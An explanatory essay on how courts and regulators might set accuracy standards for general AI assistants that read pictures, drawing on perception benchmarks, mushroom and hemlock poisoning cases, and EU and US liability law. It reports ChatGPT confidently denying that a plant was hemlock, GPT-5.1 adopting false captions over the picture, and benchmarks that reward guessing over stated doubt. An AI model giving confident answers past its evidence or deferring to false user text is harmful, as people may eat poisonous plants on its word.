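A robotaxi can be judged against a careful driver because it does one job. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese service Doubao accept any picture a user uploads, so the same model may read a road scene, a chest X-ray, a mushroom and a screenshot of a spreadsheet. Nobody designed the model specifically for any of these. The assistants run on multimodal models, which handle pictures and text together. One part of the model converts the picture into numbers, and a language model uses those numbers and the user's question to write an answer.

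### One model, many uses

The developer of a general assistant usually doesn't declare an operational design domain, as a carmaker does. The developer's terms of use may rule out medical decisions, for example, while the model still answers questions about X-rays. Tesla similarly reserved Autosteer for highways in its manual, but the car still let George McGee use it on Card Sound Road.

There is also no single kind of person to compare the model with. The natural comparison is a radiologist for an X-ray, a mycologist for a mushroom, and almost any literate adult for a screenshot. A model could outperform most people at all three tasks and still be worse than the person the user would otherwise have asked.

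The harm also depends on what the user does next. A wrong name for a mushroom does no damage in a photo album, but it can destroy the liver of someone who cooks the mushroom, and the two users may have uploaded identical pictures. If $w_u$ is the share of pictures that people upload for use $u$, $e_u$ the error rate in that use and $c_u$ the average cost of an error, then

$$\text{harm per picture} = \sum_u w_u\, e_u\, c_u$$

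The developer has most control over $e_u$, while users determine $w_u$ and much of $c_u$. Suppose that 90% of pictures are screenshots, that the model misreads 5% of them, and that each mistake costs the user $1. One picture in 10,000 shows a poisonous mushroom that somebody hopes to eat. The model calls 10% of these edible, and each such mistake does $100,000 of harm. The screenshots then cost 4.5 cents per picture and the mushrooms $1, so the mushrooms cause about 96% of the harm. Yet eliminating every one of the mushroom mistakes would raise the model's overall accuracy by only a thousandth of a percentage point. (All these figures are invented.)

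### Illusions, blur and misleading captions

*Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) introduced VIA-Bench, a set of 1,004 multiple-choice questions about optical illusions and anomalies such as a hand with six fingers. People averaged 93.30%. The best of more than 20 models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69.23%, and OpenAI's o3 came second with 60.20%. Random guessing would score 29.13%.

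Some of that gap comes from the scoring. The averages combine scores from a program that looks for an answer in the required format and from a second model that interprets the first model's response. On motion illusions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 70% with the program and 99% with the second model, so many of its apparent mistakes there were probably formatting errors. Its average using only the second model's scores is about 74%, still 20 points below people's.

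Good scores can also be misleading. GPT-4 Turbo scored 88% on the motion illusions without any pictures, apparently because it could guess that a still image doesn't move. It averaged 39.61% without pictures, which was higher than a GPT-5 model averaged with them. The anomalies are harder to guess, and on those Gemini 3 Pro scored about 44%, compared with 87% for people. Asking a model to reason step by step didn't help much. Hou and colleagues found that the reasoning tended to justify the first misreading.

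Few people need an assistant to interpret an optical illusion, so failing at one is easy to excuse. Missing an anomaly matters more. A model that counts five fingers because hands usually have five is reporting what is typical instead of what is in the picture, but doctors look at X-rays mainly to find abnormalities.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, March 2026) tested 11 openly available models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families on ordinary test pictures altered in 133 ways. Changes that made a picture look worse did not reliably lower accuracy more. On a set of mainly visual questions, severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while mild glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Some changes of resolution or shape lowered it by up to 34 points.

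Since a model can answer many questions without the picture, Saxena and colleagues also compared each loss with what the picture had contributed:

$$\text{relative corruption error} = \frac{\text{accuracy on clean pictures} - \text{accuracy on altered pictures}}{\text{accuracy on clean pictures} - \text{accuracy with no picture}}$$

Molmo2-8B answered 88.4% of the questions correctly with clean pictures and 40.0% with none. The most damaging alteration lowered its accuracy by 33.9 percentage points, or 70% of the benefit of having a picture. People can probably still answer the same questions through mild glass blur. If so, the extra mistakes would count against the models under the rule Hu and colleagues proposed. But most mild alterations lowered accuracy by a point or less, so an ordinary bad photograph usually causes few extra mistakes.

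Users also give an assistant text with their pictures, and the text can be wrong. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (September 2026), Lai and Huang tested this on 998 pictures, half of them AI-generated scenes that defy common sense. They paired each of these scenes with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect, then compared three arrangements. In the third, the model first describes the picture without seeing the sentence, and a second step weighs the description against the sentence.

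| Model | Picture only | Picture with false text | Picture described first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1 adopted the false sentence in 92% of cases. The other five models did better with the false sentence than without it. The sentence may have helped them work out what the question was about, and the prompts that included it also told the models to trust the picture first.

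Lai and Huang describe their test as a stress test, and the 7.9% is not a failure rate in actual use. When they had a different model write the false sentences for 100 of the odd pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%. An injured person could still cite the method in the third column as a reasonable alternative design, since it needs only an extra step and no new model. That argument would work for GPT-5.1 but not for Qwen3-VL Instruct, which did worse with the extra step. Three of the four models that Lai and Huang retested with the rewritten sentences also did worse with it.

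Newer models have since replaced all the leading ones in these tests, but nobody appears to have published the newer models' scores on any of the three. The closest recent evidence is Guo's check of ImageNet-A, in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol missed nearly all the wrong labels. The newest models have very likely improved on the older scores, but by how much is unknown.

### The mushroom from the housing estate

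In June 2026, someone in China photographed mushrooms picked on a housing estate and asked Doubao what they were. Doubao identified them as shaggy ink caps, which are edible. The user ate them and was poisoned. OECD's *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, lists the injury as acute kidney failure.

The fullest account of Doubao's reply comes from the company. Doubao's staff contacted the user, and Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin Group, then described the reply, according to a Beijing News report (罗, 2026, *抖音副总裁李亮回应“豆包误判蘑菇致用户中毒”*). He said it included warnings that shaggy ink caps are extremely easy to confuse with the poisonous green-spored parasol and that a picture alone could not rule out a toxic lookalike. It also included strong advice not to eat the mushrooms if they were wild.

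The danger was foreseeable. France's health ministry had advised against mushroom-recognition apps since 2019, according to a document from the Assemblée nationale. French poison centres linked such apps to 30 of the 1,923 mushroom poisonings they recorded in the second half of 2022, two of them fatal (The Connexion, 2023). In the United States, the consumer group Public Citizen warned about mushroom chatbots in *Mushrooming Risk* (2024). In Japan, a man went to hospital after trusting an AI identification (SoraNews24, *Wakayama senior uses AI to identify wild mushrooms, gets poisoned shortly after*, 2025).

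The perception error itself is easier to forgive. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* describes a study that tested 12 identification tools on more than 100 photographs. The best tool failed almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. A botany writer quoted in 凤凰网科技's *抖音李亮回应“豆包误判蘑菇* (2026) says that even specialists can misjudge mushrooms in an area they don't know. The photograph may also lack some of the evidence. Shaggy ink caps have black spores and green-spored parasols have greenish ones, but a picture taken from above may not show the difference.

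A careful mycologist with only the photograph would probably have named both species, explained that examining the spores could distinguish them, and told the user not to eat the mushrooms. By Li's account, Doubao's reply contained most of this. But it chose one species, whose Chinese name, "chicken-leg mushroom", is familiar to shoppers from food markets. Li quoted only parts of the reply, so I can't tell how prominent the warnings were. If they were as plain as the quotations suggest, I would put this case close to the acceptable side of the line, although refusing to choose would have been safer, and the user would only have missed a meal.

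A case from January 2026 looks worse for the developer. A friend of a YouTuber named Kristi sent ChatGPT a photograph of poison hemlock from her property. LADbible reports from the screenshots that ChatGPT identified the plant as carrot foliage, cited its "finely divided and feathery leaves", and listed hemlock among the lookalikes. The friend then asked directly whether it was hemlock. According to 112.ua's *YouTuber Narrowly Avoids Death After ChatGPT Fails to Identify Poison Hemlock*, ChatGPT confidently answered no, and Google Lens later identified the plant correctly.

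Hemlock belongs to the carrot family, and Poison Control's *Can poison hemlock be deadly?* calls its relatives difficult to identify, so the first mistake may be excusable. The second answer is much harder to defend, because ChatGPT cited the feathery leaves, which hemlock also has. A careful person would have asked to see the stem, which is smooth with purple blotches on hemlock and hairy on wild carrot. ChatGPT's failure to ask resembles the one NHTSA alleges against Tesla, in which the system doesn't detect that its view is too poor to rely on. Google Lens's success suggests that the picture held enough information, though one success doesn't show that Google Lens is more reliable in general.

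Warnings also seem to reach users unevenly. A man in Zhuji spent time in intensive care in the summer of 2026 after an AI tool reportedly confirmed that his mushrooms were non-toxic, according to 大皖+'s *经AI认证为无毒”，一人吃完野蘑菇进了ICU* (2026). When a reporter asked several leading assistants on 18 August, all replied that they could not reliably tell which mushrooms are poisonous. 金羊网's *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU，专家：不采、不买、不吃野生蘑菇* (2026) describes a Wuhan family of three poisoned after an AI tool gave no warning. The parents had picked mushrooms for years and used the tool only as an extra check. The reports name neither tool, so the users may have overlooked a warning, or the developers may have added better ones after the publicity.

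### Whether a wrong answer is a product

A US federal appeals court faced almost the same facts in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose what to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The court ruled that they couldn't sue the publisher under product liability, because the ideas in a book are not a product. It treated aeronautical charts differently, comparing them to a compass, and suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

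Doubao's reply is text, like the encyclopedia, but software generated it for one user from one photograph, and that person uses it much as a pilot uses a chart.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software as a product, including software that a company runs on its own servers, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet decided a case under it. Developers release new models every few months, so most people in Europe will probably be using assistants covered by the directive before long.

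The directive's recitals also exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, and a developer could argue that a misidentified mushroom is only wrong information. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument under the old rules in *Krone* (2021). A newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and the court held that this bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The court has not yet ruled on whether the same reasoning covers AI assistants. The better reply to the developer seems to be that an assistant's function is to produce such answers, whereas a newspaper's paper and ink work equally well whatever the article recommends.

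If the directive does apply, an injured person must prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product and its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. That covers using a model to identify mushrooms, even if the terms of use forbid it.

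Courts take warnings into account, but according to the recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The developer also can't exclude its liability by contract. However, it could argue that a user who ate the mushrooms against explicit advice was partly at fault, and a court may reduce or refuse compensation for that reason.

The directive also eases the problem of proof that made the braking theory in the Key Largo case so weak. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the injured person shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume one. The developer can try to rebut that presumption. By default, the developer also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. A developer would struggle to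 use that defence for misidentified mushrooms after years of official warnings.

US law is less settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over the suicide of a teenager who had used a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review that distinction. Misidentifying a plant could fall on either side, because "This is carrot" is an expressed idea, but letting the model answer confidently from ambiguous leaves is part of the app's design.

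Two bills in Congress would take the law in different directions. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. Plaintiffs claiming a design defect would generally have to show a reasonable alternative design. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from civil suits over mistakes their systems make when professionals such as doctors use them, if the developers publish the systems' specifications and known limits. Neither bill appears to have passed.

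Neither the directive nor the bills specify how accurate a general-purpose model must be with any particular kind of picture. Courts and regulators will have to scale the standard, and they have at least five ways to do it.

### A comparator for each use

One way to set a standard is to judge each answer against the person who would normally give it, such as a radiologist for X-rays or a mycologist for mushrooms. This keeps the useful part of the careful-driver test. For a fair comparison, the expert should have only what the model had, such as a single photograph of a mushroom. This standard can be stricter or more lenient than an accuracy score, because a good expert with only a photograph often declines to answer.

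The uses are endless, however, so no standards committee could write a comparator for each. It probably doesn't need to, because a few dozen dangerous uses may account for most of the harm, as the mushrooms do in the invented example, and an ordinary careful adult could serve as the comparator for the rest. Developers don't choose what people upload, but they can find out from samples of their own traffic and from outside bodies such as poison centres.

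### Stricter duties as the harm grows

Another approach is to set the tolerated error rate by how much harm the error does. Suppose people accept a model that misnames 5% of garden flowers, and that calling a poisonous mushroom edible is 10,000 times as harmful as misnaming a flower. To keep the expected harm per picture the same, the model could call at most one in 200,000 poisonous mushrooms edible. To show this with 95% confidence, by the same statistical rule that applies to Waymo's miles, a developer would need to test the model on about 600,000 photographs of poisonous mushrooms without a single such error. No developer is likely to have that many, so the realistic way to meet the limit is for the model never to tell anyone that a wild mushroom is safe.

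The severity of an error depends on facts outside the picture. A user who shares a photo of a mushroom may want to cook it or paint it, and may not say which. A model can handle much of this uncertainty by asking whether anyone plans to eat the mushroom, or by assuming that someone might. The painter then has to read one unnecessary warning, which seems a minor inconvenience.

A regulator could also overestimate how much harm comes from AI. Leduc (2026), in *Cueillette de champignons*, blames AI for a surge of poisonings in south-west France, where the authorities counted 211 in October and told people not to use recognition apps. That count alone doesn't show how many of the victims had used an app. Service Public's *Mushroom picking* (2026) reports nearly 500 poisonings across France in September. If apps were involved as often as in late 2022, that would be about eight cases. The share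 has probably risen since, but people were mistaking poisonous mushrooms for edible ones long before they had apps.

### A duty to abstain or express doubt

A developer could instead have a duty to make its model decline or express doubt whenever the evidence is weak. The hemlock answer would breach this duty, which doesn't require the model to be good at botany.

Abstaining also has a downside. 千龙网's *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026) describes a Hong Kong woman who found an unfamiliar small crab in a cooked seafood dish and threw the whole dish away after an AI tool identified the crab from a photograph as a highly toxic species. A tool that refused all questions about eating wild animals might have left her to guess. A one-sided duty, under which the model could warn that something may be poisonous whenever it has grounds to but could never certify that anything is safe, would have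 allowed the answer she got.

Too many warnings also do harm, as phantom braking does. French poison centres say they have been overwhelmed with calls since 23 July 2026, when Google introduced AI summaries in its search results in France. According to Noovo Info's *«Manger du moisi, c'est grave?»* (2026), calls to the Marseille centre have recently been 140% above normal. In Paris, at least half the callers mention consulting Google or an AI tool, sometimes about a yogurt one day past its date. The Marseille centre has only one phone line, which emergency doctors also use when they need an antidote for a patient in a coma. The figures come from the centres, which are asking for more money, but the callers' own accounts support them.

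A warning can also become worthless through repetition. How much it tells the user about a particular mushroom depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{poisonous})}{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{edible})}$$

If the model attaches the same warning to every mushroom, the ratio is 1 and the user learns nothing about the one in the picture. The warning can still teach people not to trust photographs, but they soon stop reading it. The model should instead match its response to the danger, much as a car brakes in stages. It should reassure the user about a slightly stale yogurt, recommend throwing away a wild mushroom that nobody has eaten, and give the poison centre's number only if somebody has swallowed one.

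This works only if the model expresses uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong, and current tests may discourage that. VIA-Bench offers "Not Sure" as an option on every question but always marks it wrong, so a developer who wants a high score has an incentive to train the model to guess. Lai and Huang give half a mark for a refusal or an expression of uncertainty, which is closer to what a careful adviser would deserve.

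### Responsibility for whoever chose the use

Some companies take a general model and offer it for a specific purpose. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Added to Mushroom Foraging Facebook Group* describes "FungiFriend", a chatbot that appeared in a group where people identify mushrooms. It advised members to sauté a species that accumulates arsenic. The mistake was about cooking rather than a picture, but it shows why the deployer (whoever puts the model to a particular use) should bear some responsibility. Whoever added the chatbot to that group knew what people would ask, while the developer of the underlying model may not have.

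But a deployer usually can't inspect the model and may not have the money to pay for a serious injury. If the deployer bore all the responsibility, the developer would have less reason to reduce mistakes that every deployer inherits. Lummis's bill partly addresses this by protecting developers only if they publish the model's limits, so a hospital could learn that a model does badly with blurred X-rays before buying it. The EU directive goes further and lets an injured person claim against both the developer of a defective component, such as a model inside another company's app, and the maker of the app. The two companies can then divide the cost.

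The developers of Doubao and ChatGPT offer their assistants directly to the public, so there is often nobody else to hold responsible except the user who chose to ask about a mushroom. Making the user responsible for everything would amount to having no standard. OECD's *South Korean Authorities Warn Against Using AI for Wild Mushroom Identification* (2026) reports that the country's forestry and rural agencies have warned the public not to rely on AI for mushrooms, noting that only 17% of native species are confirmed as edible. This advice is sensible, but people who would eat a mushroom after asking a chatbot are probably less likely than others to follow it.

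### Expectations that rise with capability

The last approach is to expect more from better models. A person who has seen an assistant pass medical exams and write working software will reasonably expect it to count the fingers on a hand. Under the consumer-expectations test, the standard rises automatically because people base their expectations on what they have seen a product do.

A model's general capability is a poor guide to its perception. *The Perceptual Observatory* (Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2025) compared three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available model, that differ mainly in the size of their language component. The task was to match a photograph of a face with an altered version of it among four options, so guessing would score 25%. When the face was redrawn in another visual style, the smallest model scored 23%, the middle one 10% and the largest 32%, while people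 scored above 95%. The quality of the largest model's writing would have given users little warning of this weakness.

The developer would have known this, or could have found out by testing. That is a reason to base the standard on how the developer presents the model as well as on its capability. For example, if ChatGPT explains a wrong plant identification in a botanist's language, users can reasonably expect a botanist's care.

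Developers might also object that rising expectations penalise progress, because the company with the best model would owe the most. Under the EU directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists or comes out later, which partly answers the objection. This protection is weaker for an older assistant that the developer still runs on its own servers than for the robot lawnmower sold in 2019, because the developer controls the assistant every day and the directive can hold a manufacturer liable for failing to supply an update that safety requires. Once an inexpensive change would stop the assistant from calling hemlock a carrot, the developer can't rely on the model's original release date.
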